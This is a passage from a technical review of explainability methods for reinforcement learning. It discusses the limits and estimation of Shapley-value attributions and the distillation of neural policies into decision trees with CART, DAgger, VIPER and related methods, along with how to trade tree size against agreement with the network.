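- The method is linear: if the output is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone. This is a different condition from Shapley's linearity axiom.

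Marginal Shapley values have both properties. Conditional values fail the linearity condition when features are correlated, as the credit for B shows, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. They are no safer for this purpose, because they can credit a feature that never affects the network's output.

The theorem assumes that the feature can take any value in an interval around its present one, and that the background data include values in that interval but outside the neighbourhood the user asks about. It also assumes that, for any local behaviour the user wants to test for, the class of possible models includes models that behave that way in the neighbourhood and follow simple piecewise linear functions elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size can represent such functions.

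Under these assumptions, suppose a user sees only the attributions in one state and wants to decide between two local behaviours, such as an output that rises with a feature and one that falls. Call the rising behaviour the null hypothesis. The test's specificity is the chance that it accepts a rising model, and its sensitivity is the chance that it rejects a falling one, each taken for the worst model of its kind. The theorem states that

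$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

A coin toss that ignores the model achieves equality. Therefore, if a test correctly identifies falling models at least 90% of the time, there must be at least one rising model for which it is wrong at least 90% of the time.

The proof uses the fact that an attribution depends on the model's average output over the background data, and therefore on how the model behaves far from the state being explained. Given any local behaviour and any number, one can build a model that has that behaviour near the state and that number as its attribution. In a simple example, there is one feature *x*, spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the explained state is *x* = 0. The outputs *x*, −*x* and 0 all average 0 and all equal 0 at that state, so the attribution is 0 in each case, even though the first output is rising there, the second is falling and the third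 is flat.

This result covers the worst case, and attributions might be more reliable for trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They used the attributions to predict whether increasing a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP's predictions were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, which measure the slope of the output at the state, did much better on some of the datasets with named features but failed on others. None of these networks was a reinforcement learning policy, and yes/no features like B and E don't meet the assumption about intervals.

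Their remedy is to change the input and run the model. If there is a known limit on how fast the output can change, a modest number of trials will find any change large enough to matter. They calculate that when ten features are varied together by up to 5%, about 20,000 runs would detect a change of more than 1% in the output with over 90% probability and no false alarms. That is a lot of runs for one question, but small networks run quickly.

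### Exact values and sampling

The problems described so far remain even when SHAP values are computed exactly. In practice, estimating the values also introduces error. More computation reduces this error, but not the difference between two definitions.

Exact enumeration computes *v*(*C*) for every coalition and applies Shapley's formula. With *n* features there are 2^*n* coalitions, so CartPole has 16 and the spacecraft has 256. If each marginal average uses 100 background states, explaining one spacecraft state takes 25,600 runs of the network, which is manageable. With 36 features there are about 69 billion coalitions.

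Permutation sampling uses the fact that a Shapley value is an average over orderings:

1. Draw a random ordering of the features.
2. Start with nothing known and reveal the features in that order, recording how much *v* changes at each step.
3. Repeat for *m* orderings and average the changes for each feature.

The typical error is the standard deviation of a feature's contributions divided by √*m*, where *m* is the number of orderings, so halving the error takes four times as many orderings. The conditional value of B is the mean of two equally likely contributions, 0.49 and 0, whose standard deviation is 0.245. With 100 orderings, the typical error is about 0.025, which is larger than the difference of 0.01 between B and E, and B would rank above E in about 38% of runs. Reducing the error to 0.001 would take about 60,000 orderings. The marginal values don't have this error, because B contributes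 0 and E 0.5 in every ordering.

KernelSHAP, the best-known general estimator, turns the calculation into a regression. It samples coalitions, estimates *v* for each one, and finds the numbers φ_*i* whose sum over each coalition comes closest to *v*(*C*) − *v*(∅), while requiring that all of them together add up to *v*(*F*) − *v*(∅). Each squared error has the weight

$$k(C)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|C|}\,|C|\,(n-|C|)}.$$

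With four features, coalitions of one or three features each have a weight of 0.25, and coalitions of two each have a weight of 0.125. With these weights, a regression over all coalitions returns the exact Shapley values. In the two-feature example, the conditional version minimizes (0.49 − φ_B)² + (0.5 − φ_E)² subject to φ_B + φ_E = 0.5, which again gives φ_B = 0.245 and φ_E = 0.255.

But the usual KernelSHAP software wouldn't return those numbers. Janzing and colleagues recount that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages in 2017, found them hard to compute, and substituted marginal averages, assuming that the features are independent. For this network, the software would therefore converge on 0 and 0.5. If an analyst treats these as approximations of the conditional values, each is off by 0.245, and more sampling won't reduce the error.

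Conditional averages are hard to compute because two visited states rarely match exactly when features are continuous. One method gives more weight to background states whose known features are close to those of the explained state, but someone has to decide what counts as close. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* develops two other methods. One trains a generative model to fill in plausible values for the missing features, and the other trains a model to predict *v*(*C*) directly from the known features.

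### Faster methods for networks and trees

Some estimators run faster by using the structure of the model. DeepSHAP passes contributions through a neural network layer by layer, from the output back to the inputs. GradientSHAP builds on integrated gradients, which follows a straight line from a baseline state to the state being explained. For each feature, integrated gradients averages the slope of the output with respect to that feature along the line, then multiplies the average by the change in the feature's value. GradientSHAP does this from many background states and averages the results.

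Integrating gradients along a straight line doesn't generally give Shapley values. For the output *x*₁*x*₂², with baseline (0, 0) and explained state (1, 1), integrated gradients assign 1/3 to *x*₁ and 2/3 to *x*₂. The Shapley values are 1/2 each, because neither feature adds anything until the other is present. Gradient methods also need an output that changes smoothly, so they can explain a DQN's estimated returns but not its chosen action, which jumps from one label to another.

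TreeSHAP computes exact values for decision trees and tree ensembles without going through every coalition. The original version follows both branches when a node tests an unknown feature, and weights each branch by the share of training data that took it. Janzing and colleagues note that the SHAP software later switched to marginal averages for trees. TreeSHAP is fast and has no sampling error, but it can't run on a neural network.

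Beechey and Şimşek designed FastSVERL for reinforcement learning, and it estimates conditional values. To explain behaviour, it trains one model to predict the network's action probabilities from states with randomly masked features. States that match on the unmasked features give this model the same input, so its best prediction is the average of their action probabilities, which is the conditional *v*(*C*). A second model takes a complete state and outputs the Shapley values of all its features at once. It is trained on KernelSHAP's regression problem, and a final correction divides any discrepancy in the total equally among the features. After training, each explanation takes a single pass through this second model.

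On a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with 8 features and 53 states, where exact values are available, every component reached a mean squared error below 0.01. That threshold is not very strict, because it corresponds to a typical error of 0.1, which on a probability scale would be a large part of a Shapley value such as 0.245.

Versions with 24, 30 and 36 features are too large to check. On these, the first model took between 1.1 and 1.3 million training updates and the second between 0.7 and 0.8 million, with no clear increase as the game grew. The training errors ended between about 0.001 and 0.004, but Beechey and Şimşek warn that these don't measure accuracy, because the second model learns to explain the first model's approximations. They also describe a variant that drops the first model and uses one randomly drawn matching state in each update. On the small game, this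 halved the training time and matched the accuracy obtained with exact averages. However, it requires a supply of matching states, which is hard to get when features are continuous.

### XRL-Bench and its masking tests

Many estimators are available, and *XRL-Bench* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to rank them for reinforcement learning. It compared seven methods, including one it introduced, on four tasks with named or numbered features, among them CartPole and the simulated spacecraft.

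TabularSHAP records states and actions from the network, fits an ensemble of decision trees to them, and runs TreeSHAP on the ensemble. The resulting values are Shapley values of the trees. If the trees predict the network's action from a correlated feature that the network ignores, as a tree that tests B would, that feature receives the credit. Using a marginal definition doesn't prevent this, because the definition is applied to the trees rather than the network.

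Xiong and colleagues scored each method with four tests they call fidelity metrics. None of the four measures how often a surrogate chooses the same action as the network, which is what fidelity means for a decision tree.

- AIM sets the features that the explanation ranks highest to zero and measures how often the model's action stays the same. Lower is better.
- AUM does this with the lowest-ranked features. Higher is better.
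- PGI adds a little random noise to the highest-ranked features and measures the average change in the output. Higher is better.
- PGU adds the noise to the lowest-ranked features. Lower is better.

They repeated each test for every possible number of features and combined the results into one score. On CartPole, three of the methods scored as follows:

| Method | AIM (lower is better) | AUM (higher is better) | PGI (higher is better) | PGU (lower is better) |
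|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularSHAP | 0.134 | 0.960 | 0.452 | 0.522 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.377 | 0.740 | 0.651 | 0.324 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.268 | 0.827 | 0.655 | 0.312 |

TabularSHAP had the best AIM and AUM scores of all seven methods on this task, and the best in seven of the eight comparisons across the four tasks. But its noise scores on CartPole were reversed, because noise in the features it ranked lowest changed the output more than noise in the features it ranked highest. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to the uncertainty that random perturbations introduce. That can't be the whole explanation, since DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP had their scores in the right order under the same test. The trees may depend on different features from the network, though we can't tell from the scores alone.

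Masking with zeros also has a weakness, because zero is a real and very common reading in CartPole. A state of four zeros is a motionless cart in the centre of the track with the pole upright. Setting the angle to zero therefore gives the network the input for an upright pole instead of hiding the angle. The test measures how the network responds to that false value, and a different filler value could change the ranking. Xiong and colleagues also ranked the features both with and without regard to sign and kept whichever result was better, which inflates the scores.

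TabularSHAP has still been useful in practice. At the games company NetEase, where the team works, a bot in a fighting game kept repeating a basic attack when it should have moved on to a special one. The SHAP values pointed to an input that marked the special attack as unavailable. Engineers traced this to a programming error that misreported whether the bot was on the ground. Once they fixed it, the bot learned the move, which confirmed the lead from the SHAP values. TabularSHAP's speed also helped. With 520 features, it took 0.003 seconds per explanation, while GradientSHAP averaged around 10 seconds.

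### Do better scores help the people who use the explanations?

Outside reinforcement learning, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, compared eight definitions of Shapley values, including marginal, conditional and several fixed baselines. They used models that flag risks such as fraud and bad credit. Their 37 participants, who included professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews, some with explanations and some without.

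No definition made the participants' decisions measurably more accurate, but several made participants more confident. That combination is hazardous when someone has to approve an automatic decision. Conditional values multiplied the odds of a higher confidence rating by 1.58 compared with no explanation, while marginal values had no clear effect.

The standard metrics didn't predict which explanations people would find clear. Filling in missing features with zeros gave the best result on a deletion test, which removes the top-ranked features and measures how quickly the model becomes uncertain. Participants rated the resulting explanations the least clear of the eight. Explanations that concentrated the credit on a few features were associated with lower confidence, although designers often assume such explanations are easier to use.

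Oliveira e Silva and colleagues used one kind of estimator throughout, a trained model similar in design to FastSVERL's, so that only the definitions would differ. But it picked the same top feature as a slower, more exact calculation 80% of the time for marginal values and 63% for conditional ones. Some of the differences participants saw between definitions may therefore have come from estimation error.

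## Distilling the network into a decision tree

A Shapley explanation covers one state at a time, whereas a decision tree gives an action for every state. Analysts usually build the tree by distillation, which means training it on the network's own choices:

1. Choose the features that the tree can test.
2. Run the network in the environment, and record each state it visits and the action it takes there.
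3. Fit a tree to the recorded pairs.
4. Let the tree act in the environment, and record the states it reaches.
5. Run the network on those states without letting it act, and record the actions it would have taken.
6. Add the new pairs to the old ones, refit the tree, and repeat from step 4.

Some analysts stop after step 3. For example, Qian and colleagues ran each network for 1,000 episodes and fitted one tree to everything it did.

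### How CART chooses a split

Most of these trees come from CART (Classification and Regression Trees), an algorithm that Leo Breiman and colleagues published in 1984. CART starts with all the recorded states in one group. It tries every feature and every threshold between two recorded values, and keeps the split that leaves the two groups least mixed in their actions. It then splits each group in the same way, until every group contains a single action or the tree reaches a size limit.

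A common measure of how mixed a group is, called Gini impurity, is

$$G = 1-\sum_a p_a^2,$$

where *p_a* is the share of the group's states in which the network takes action *a*. It is 0 if the network always takes the same action and 0.5 if it takes two actions equally often. The score of a split is the average impurity of its two groups, weighted by their sizes.

Suppose a network follows the one-line CartPole rule, so that it pushes right when three times the pole's angle plus its angular velocity is above zero. An analyst records eight states:

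| Angular velocity | Angle | Network's action |
|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | 0.02 | left |
| −0.15 | 0.01 | left |
| −0.08 | 0.04 | right |
| −0.05 | −0.01 | left |
| −0.02 | −0.03 | left |
| 0.04 | 0.00 | right |
| 0.12 | −0.02 | right |
| 0.20 | 0.03 | right |

The impurity at the start is 0.5. Each feature has seven thresholds, so CART compares 14 splits. The best is "angular velocity at most 0.01". Five states pass this test, four with the action left and one with the action right, so their impurity is 1 − (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.32. The other three states all have the action right, so their impurity is 0. The split's score is 5/8 × 0.32 = 0.2, while the best split on the angle scores 0.33. In the group of five, the one state with the action right has the largest angle, so the test "angle at most 0.03" separates it from the other four. The finished tree has three leaves and matches the network in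 all eight states.

The tree doesn't match the network everywhere. With an angle of 0.03 and an angular velocity of −0.02, the network pushes right, because 0.09 − 0.02 is positive, but the tree pushes left. The two differ because the network's boundary between left and right is a sloping line, which the tree approximates with one horizontal and one vertical cut.

CART uses impurity because counting errors can fail to distinguish one split from another. *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem. Suppose a group has eight lefts and two rights, and a split separates five of the lefts from the rest. The best guess is still left on both sides, so the number of errors stays at two. The impurity falls from 0.32 to 0.24, reflecting the progress made by the split.

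### When the tree leaves the network's states

A tree trained only on states the network visited can fail badly when it chooses the actions. One wrong push can tip the pole further than it ever tipped under the network's control. The training data contain no examples of such states, so the tree's next action is close to a guess, and another wrong push takes the pole even further from the states in the data.

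Li, Yu and colleagues quote a bound on the damage. Let *J* be the expected total cost over *T* steps, with a cost of at most 1 per step, and let ε be the tree's error rate on the states the network visits. Then

$$J(\text{tree})\le J(\text{network})+T^2\varepsilon.$$

In an episode of *T* steps, a tree with error rate ε makes up to *T*ε errors on average. Each error can spoil up to *T* steps, so the total loss can reach *T*²ε steps. With 500 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, *T*ε is 0.5, but *T*²ε is 250, half of a perfect CartPole score. This is a worst case, since a tree can often recover from a single bad push.

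DAgger (dataset aggregation), which Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell published in 2011, fixes the problem by adding steps 4 to 6 of the procedure. The tree's mistakes determine which states enter the data, but the labels always come from the network. If the tree lets the pole tip too far, the next round of data includes the action the network would take in that state.

Using data from the tree's own play can improve its score considerably. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, Li, Yu and colleagues compared two versions of a tree-fitting method with the same size limit. The tree scored 21.0 when fitted with data from its own play, but −7.6 when fitted only with states the network visited.

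DAgger has two drawbacks. Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025) point out in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* that the analyst needs the network and the environment throughout, so a fixed log of past behaviour isn't enough. Li, Yu and colleagues add that the network may never encounter some of the new states, yet these states still affect the structure of the tree. That is worth accepting if the tree will replace the network, but if the tree is meant to explain the network, some of its branches may cover situations that only the tree gets into.

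### VIPER line by line

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, found that DAgger produced much larger trees than necessary, because it treats every disagreement as equally serious. Their algorithm, VIPER, gives more weight to states where a mistake would be expensive. Its inputs are the network, a Q-function (a value function with a value for each action in each state), a number of rounds *N*, and a number of episodes per round *M*. It runs as follows:

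1. Start with an empty dataset.
2. Make the network the acting policy, so that the first round collects the network's own states.
3. Run *M* episodes with the acting policy, and label every state with the network's action.
4. Add these pairs to the dataset.
5. Draw a new training set from the dataset, choosing each pair with a probability proportional to its state's weight.
6. Fit a tree to the new training set with CART, and make this tree the acting policy.
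7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 until there are *N* trees, then return the one that performs best in validation.

The weight of a state *s* is

$$\tilde\ell(s)=V(s)-\min_a Q(s,a),$$

where *V*(*s*) is the expected return from following the network. The weight is therefore the loss from taking the worst possible action once. Suppose that in one CartPole state the pole is about to fall, and the expected returns are 90 for pushing right and 10 for pushing left. In another state the pole is upright, and they are 95 and 94. The weights are 80 and 1, so the first state is 80 times as likely to be drawn. A small tree will get the first state right even if that means getting several states like the second wrong.

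Resampling has the same effect on average as multiplying each error by its weight, and it lets analysts use CART unchanged. DAgger's theoretical guarantees require a kind of optimization that CART doesn't perform, so Bastani and colleagues describe the method as a heuristic when it is used with trees.

For networks that output action probabilities and have no Q-function, Bastani and colleagues substitute the logarithm of the probability, Q(*s*, *a*) = log π(*s*, *a*). They base this on a form of reinforcement learning in which an action's probability is proportional to the exponential of its Q-value. The logarithm then equals the Q-value minus a constant for each state, and the constant cancels when one action's value is subtracted from another's. If *V* is the value of the preferred action, a state with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 has a weight of 4.6, and one with 0.6 and 0.4 has a weight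 of 0.4. For a network trained in some other way, these weights measure the gap between the network's action probabilities, which may be only weakly related to how much reward a mistake would lose.

In Pong, Bastani and colleagues recorded the smallest tree that reached a given score under each method:

| Score | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
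| 21 (perfect) | 769 | 7,967 |

The paper summarizes this as a tenfold reduction, although the ratio ranges from 4 to 27. The perfect VIPER tree took 80 rounds of 10 episodes each. On a version of CartPole, a tree with a single test earned a perfect score. A tree for a simulated running robot needed 9,757 nodes to earn 4,014 points, while the network earned 4,189.

### Policy-improvement criteria

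VIPER's weight for a state depends only on the worst action, which matters when there are more than two actions. Suppose that moving up in Pong is worth 10, staying still 9.9 and moving down 0. The state then has a weight of 10, and VIPER penalizes a tree that stays still as heavily as one that moves down.

Li, Yu and colleagues avoid this by using the advantage of each action, *A*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*). Their method, Dpic, chooses splits and leaf actions to minimize the sum of −*A*(*s*, tree(*s*)) over the recorded states. In the Pong example, staying still adds 0.1 to this sum and moving down adds 10. But where several actions are almost equally good, minimizing the sum does little to make the tree match the network, so they also tested a version that adds a fixed penalty for each disagreement.

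The penalty matters most for small trees. On CartPole, where 200 was a perfect score, trees limited to three nodes averaged 17.8 without the penalty and 175.7 with it. Plain copying also averaged 175.7. With a limit of 31 nodes, trees without the penalty averaged 199.2, against 190.0 for plain copying. One of the four Dpic variants had the best average in 15 of 18 comparisons on three control tasks. However, the researchers chose the size of the penalty based on the returns it produced, which favours their method.

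The Pong result is more interesting for explanation. Dpic performed about as well as VIPER while learning only from the network's own states. Its tree also visited states more like the network's, with a difference score of 0.087 compared with 0.345 for VIPER. A tree that stays close to the network's states at least describes the situations in which the network acts.

Dispoto and colleagues apply a similar idea to a linear policy. They collect episodes from the network once, with a Q-value for every action. They then adjust the linear policy to increase its advantage and bring its action probabilities closer to the network's.

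### Several agents and optimal trees

With several agents, one tree's mistakes change the situations the others face. Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022) propose two extensions of VIPER for this setting, IVIPER and MAVIPER. IVIPER fits a tree for one agent at a time while the other agents keep following their networks. MAVIPER grows all the trees together, one level at a time. Before each split, it predicts what the other agents' finished trees will do and discards states in which too few of them would act correctly. The intuition is that one agent's correct action helps little if its teammates act incorrectly.

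In three simulated environments, with trees of depth six at most, IVIPER and MAVIPER generally beat simpler methods, and the MAVIPER agents coordinated better. Milani and colleagues intend to deploy the trees, so they judge them by how well they perform. IVIPER seems the more natural choice for explaining a network, because its tree acts alongside the original networks, while a MAVIPER tree is fitted to work with other trees.

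For small problems, a solver can find the best tree of a given size without copying a trained network. Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, write the task and the tree as one optimization problem and give it to a standard solver. Their method, OMDT, needs the exact probability and reward of every transition, and they tested it on problems with at most 2,424 states. After two hours, its depth-three trees beat VIPER's on eight of 13 problems and tied on three. The solver proved its tree optimal on seven of the 13.

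OMDT also showed why copying can go wrong when the tree is small. In one task, an agent crosses a slippery 12-by-12 grid with holes. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is optimal, VIPER's tree scored 0.19 and OMDT's scored 0.68. The optimal policy that VIPER copied often goes through the right-hand side of the grid, and VIPER used some of its eight leaves to reproduce what that policy does there. But VIPER's tree never reached that side, and it had too few leaves left to avoid the holes on the left.

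Some of the gap comes from CART, which picks the best split at each point without looking ahead. If the right action depends on whether two yes/no features are equal, and all four combinations are equally common, splitting on either one alone doesn't reduce the impurity, even though testing one and then the other would determine the right action. On a task built around this pattern, VIPER scored 0.34 and OMDT scored 1.00.

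Papers from 2026 vary in how much of this they use. *ReShap* and *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* both fit trees to a fixed set of recorded pairs, and the latter uses 100,000 of them. *The Shadow Price of Intelligence* distils a policy for lowering the quality of a language-model service when demand is high. It weights each state by how often it occurs and judges the tree by the extra cost of its choices, although the policy it copies is an exact solution, not a network. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* starts with a large distilled tree and prunes it step by step, measuring how each cut affects the reward.

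### Hard, soft and linear-leaf trees

All the trees so far are hard trees, in which every test sends a state one way or the other. In a soft tree, each test sends the state both ways with different weights, and the output is a weighted average of the leaves' outputs. For example, a soft test might send 70% of a state to a leaf that pushes right with probability 0.9, and 30% to a leaf that does so with probability 0.1. The tree pushes right with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. Because this output changes smoothly, analysts can train the whole tree by gradient descent, as they would a neural network.

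A soft tree is harder to read because every leaf contributes to every action. Analysts often convert it to a hard tree, but that changes the policy. In the example, the probability of pushing right rises from 0.66 to 0.9. Vos and Verwer note that a converted tree has no performance guarantee. They left one such method out of their comparison because its trees did no better than random play.

Training can also be unstable, because a change near the top of a soft tree alters which states reach the tests below. *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) deals with this by growing the tree gradually and letting some branches become deeper than others. Given enough nodes, these trees came closer to the original controller's reward than full trees of the same size.

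A third option is to put a linear formula in each leaf. This suits actions that vary continuously, such as the forces in Al-Tamari and Kadour's pole-balancing task, where a formula might increase the force with the pole's angle. Bastani and colleagues balanced a pole using a tree with one test and two linear leaves, though they were copying a classical controller, not a network. However, a reader has to understand a formula in each leaf, and Vos and Verwer consider such trees hard to interpret.

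For discrete actions, a hard tree seems the best choice if people are going to read it, because they see the same tree that the analyst tested. For continuous actions, trees with linear leaves are often worth the extra reading.

### Which features the tree can test

The tree can use different inputs from the network. The Pong network that Bastani and colleagues copied takes images, but their tree tests positions and speeds extracted from those images. DAgger and VIPER still work because the network only has to supply labels.

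Adding relations between features, such as distances, as inputs can make a tree much smaller. Suppose an agent should move up whenever the ball is above its paddle, and the ball and paddle can each be at any of ten heights. A tree that compares one height at a time with a fixed threshold needs at least 19 leaves to get every combination right. If the analyst adds the difference between the two heights as a feature, two leaves are enough. Similarly, a feature equal to three times the angle plus the angular velocity would separate the eight CartPole states with a single test.

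In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, the most common feature in the trees is the distance to the nearest target, which 18% of the tests use. Another 9% use the distance to the boundary. These percentages count tests in the trees and don't measure how the networks use the features.

Leaving a feature out of the tree's inputs can hide what the network depends on. In the two-feature Pong example, the network follows the opponent's paddle (E) and ignores the ball (B). If the analyst gives CART only B, the tree moves up when the ball is above the agent's paddle, and it matches the network in 99% of visited states. The features Bastani and colleagues list for their Pong tree describe the ball and the agent's paddle, but not the opponent's. Their tree plays perfectly, but it could not have revealed a dependence on the opponent like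 the one Delfosse and colleagues found in other Pong agents. An analyst who wants an explanation should therefore include every feature the network could be using, and add relations to the original features rather than replace them.

### Networks with memory

Some networks have an internal memory, so their actions depend on earlier observations as well as the current one. A tree that tests only the current observation can't reproduce this dependence. Suppose each observation gives the ball's position but not its direction, and that at a certain position the network moves up if the ball is rising, which it is 70% of the time, and down otherwise. The tree always outputs the same action for that position, so it can agree with the network there at most 70% of the time, no matter how large it is or how much data the analyst collects.

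The usual remedy is to turn the relevant history into features. The Pong tree of Bastani and colleagues can test the ball's velocity and the paddle's velocity, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), none of which is visible in a single frame. The analyst can also include the last few observations or the previous action. If the analyst instead gave the tree the contents of the network's memory, the tree would test numbers with no obvious meaning.

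Memory complicates DAgger too. To find out what the network would do in a state that the tree has reached, the analyst has to run the network through the tree's episode from the beginning up to that state, so that its memory contains the right history.

### SILVER and the use of Shapley vectors

SILVER, the method of Li and colleagues, is an attempt to use attributions in building the copy itself. It works as follows:

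1. Run the network, and compute the Shapley values of all the features in each visited state. The list of values for one state is its Shapley vector.
2. Sort the vectors into as many clusters as there are actions, using k-means, a standard algorithm that groups nearby points.
3. For each pair of clusters, find vectors that are about equally far from both centres. These are the boundary points.
4. Look up the states that the boundary points came from.
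5. Fit a linear formula to those states, and use it as the dividing line between the two actions.

For one CartPole network, the resulting rule pushes the cart right when the sum of 0.193 times the cart's position, 0.523 times its velocity, the pole's angle and the pole's angular velocity exceeds 0.0014. The rule is compact and sensible, but that does not show whether the Shapley values helped to find it.

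The clusters of SHAP values are at best an indirect way to recover the network's actions, which the analyst has already recorded as labels. By the efficiency axiom, the SHAP values in each state add up to the network's action minus its average action. If a CartPole network pushes left (−1) and right (+1) equally often, its average action is 0, so the values in each state add up to the action itself.

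The Shapley values might still help to choose which states to learn from, since states near the boundary are the most informative. But their total can't identify these states, because it is the same whether the network is about to switch actions or far from switching. If a state's attributions are equally far from two cluster centres, a small change in the state still might not change the action. For a network that outputs probabilities, a more direct way to find boundary states is to look for those in which the two most likely actions have almost equal probabilities.

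With more actions, the clusters become ambiguous, so Qian and Zhao run the network on each boundary point and fit trees to the actions it outputs. They reduce a thousand episodes of play to one boundary point for each pair of actions, which gives 36 training examples for the nine actions of Ms. Pac-Man and 153 for the 18 actions of another Atari game, Road Runner. One of the Road Runner trees matched its network's action in only 54.7% of states.

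A year later, *ReShap* dropped the selection. Qian and colleagues still compute Shapley values for every recorded state, but they fit the tree to all the states and actions, so it would be the same without the Shapley values. To show that attributions make a tree a better copy of the network, an analyst would have to fit one tree to states chosen by their Shapley vectors and another to the same number of states chosen at random or by the network's uncertainty. The analyst would then compare both trees' actions with the network's on new states.

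## Choosing a tree that people can read

A distilled tree with more leaves can match the network more closely but is harder to read, so the analyst has to choose how many leaves to allow.

### Size against agreement

*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* plots tree depth against agreement on held-out states for networks that steer a team of five simulated drones.

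| Maximum depth | Agreement | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91.2% | 8.8% |
| 12 | 95.4% | 4.6% |
| 15 | 97.9% | 2.1% |
| 20 | 98.3% | 1.7% |

Increasing the depth from 10 to 12 removed almost half of the disagreements, but increasing it from 15 to 20 removed only about a fifth and raised the number of leaves per tree from about 1,800 to 4,200. The researchers chose depth 15 because their automatic safety checks took 71% longer at depth 20. That is a sensible way to choose a tree for automatic checking, but it doesn't help a human reader, because even a tree of depth 10 can have up to 1,024 leaves.

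If people are going to read the tree, the analyst should first decide the largest size they can follow, then fit the best tree of that size and report how often it agrees with the policy, even if agreement is low. Starting from a target such as 99% agreement could produce a tree too large for anyone to read.

In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) first limited their decision tree to 100 leaves and then measured how often it matched the network, which chooses among 219 ways of switching the connections in a simulated power grid. The tree chose the network's preferred action in 78.3% of test states, so it was wrong about that action in roughly one state in five. It chose one of the network's top three actions in 99.9% of test states.

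They also recorded only states in which at least one power line was above 85% of its limit. This restricts the region of inputs that the surrogate is supposed to describe, which *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) calls coverage. With a smaller region, a tree of the same size can usually match the model more closely, or a smaller tree can match it equally well. But an accurate tree for a tiny region isn't much use, so the analyst should state the region along with the tree's size and its agreement with the model.

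The tree size needed varies greatly between tasks. Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues fitted trees of different depths to DQNs in *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020). On CartPole, agreement hardly changed between depths 2 and 9. On MountainCar, where a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, agreement rose with every added level. In a racing game played from screen pixels, trees needed a depth of 16 to match the network almost perfectly on a single track, and 20 to exceed 99% agreement on a set of three. Al-Tamari and Kadour chose a depth of seven for their pole-balancing tree as a compromise between complexity and readability. That depth may suit pole balancing, but a tree that shallow would copy the racing network poorly.

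### Why depth alone misleads

A tree's depth limits how many tests a reader must follow to find the action for one state, but trees of the same depth can differ greatly in size. In a tree of depth 15, the reader follows at most 15 tests. A full tree of depth *d* has 2^*d* leaves, so a tree of depth 15 can have as many as 32,768. It can also have as few as 16, if every test has at least one branch that leads straight to a leaf.

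The power-grid tree has a depth of 18, compared with 15 for the drone trees, but it has only 100 leaves, which a balanced tree could fit into a depth of seven. One leaf within the top three levels covers 89.6% of the samples, so those samples need at most three tests. The other 99 leaves cover the remaining 10.4%. Even if all of those samples needed 18 tests, the average would be 0.896 × 3 + 0.104 × 18 ≈ 4.6 tests.

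The number of leaves, the longest path, and the average number of tests per visited state together give a better idea of how readable a tree is than depth alone. Limiting the number of leaves instead of the depth when fitting the tree also makes sense, because the tree can then grow long branches only where they are needed. *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* grows uneven trees in this way, with between 3 and 31 tests each.

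### Cutting a tree down

CART sometimes splits a group even though it predicts the same action on both sides. If both branches of a test end in leaves with the same action, the analyst can replace the test with a single leaf without changing what the tree does. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* repeats this step after each of its other cuts. Analysts should do it before they count leaves, since the extra tests make a tree look more complicated than the policy it represents.

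Further cuts do change the policy. The pruning method in the same paper counts how often each node is visited, removes the least-visited ones, and reruns the tree to check its return. If the return falls too far, it undoes the cut and tries a smaller one. In most tasks, the return fell gradually at first and then dropped sharply. Pruning reduced a CartPole tree from eight leaves to six with no loss of performance.

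Average return doesn't always fall steadily as the tree gets smaller. In a version of the spacecraft task with continuous engine power, the tree's average return was 236.5 with 1,024 leaves, 163.5 with 126, and 206.4 with 32. Returns varied widely between episodes, so this order may be partly chance, but testing several small sizes is worthwhile before concluding that a task needs a large tree.

If the tree is meant to explain the network, the analyst should check its agreement with the network rather than its return after cutting each branch, because a branch may add nothing to the return and still describe something the network does.

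### Following one decision and grasping the policy

In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) distinguish two ways a policy can be easy to understand. A person may be able to work out its action in a given state, or to read through the whole policy. They take the distinction from Zachary Lipton, who pointed out that a person can find a single action without reading the entire tree.

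One of their examples is a linear policy for MountainCar. It computes three scores from the car's position *p* and velocity *v*, and takes the action with the highest score:

- Push left: 0.969*p* − 30.830*v* + 0.575
- Don't push: −0.205*p* + 22.592*v* − 0.63
- Push right: −0.763*p* + 8.237*v* + 0.054

At *p* = −0.5 and *v* = 0.01, the scores are −0.218, −0.302 and 0.518, so the policy pushes right. At *v* = −0.01, they are 0.399, −0.753 and 0.353, so it pushes left. Each decision takes twelve arithmetic operations and two comparisons. The whole policy fits on three lines, but few readers would see from the coefficients what it does. A tree could show with one test that, at this position, the policy pushes left when the velocity is below about −0.009 and right at almost any higher velocity.

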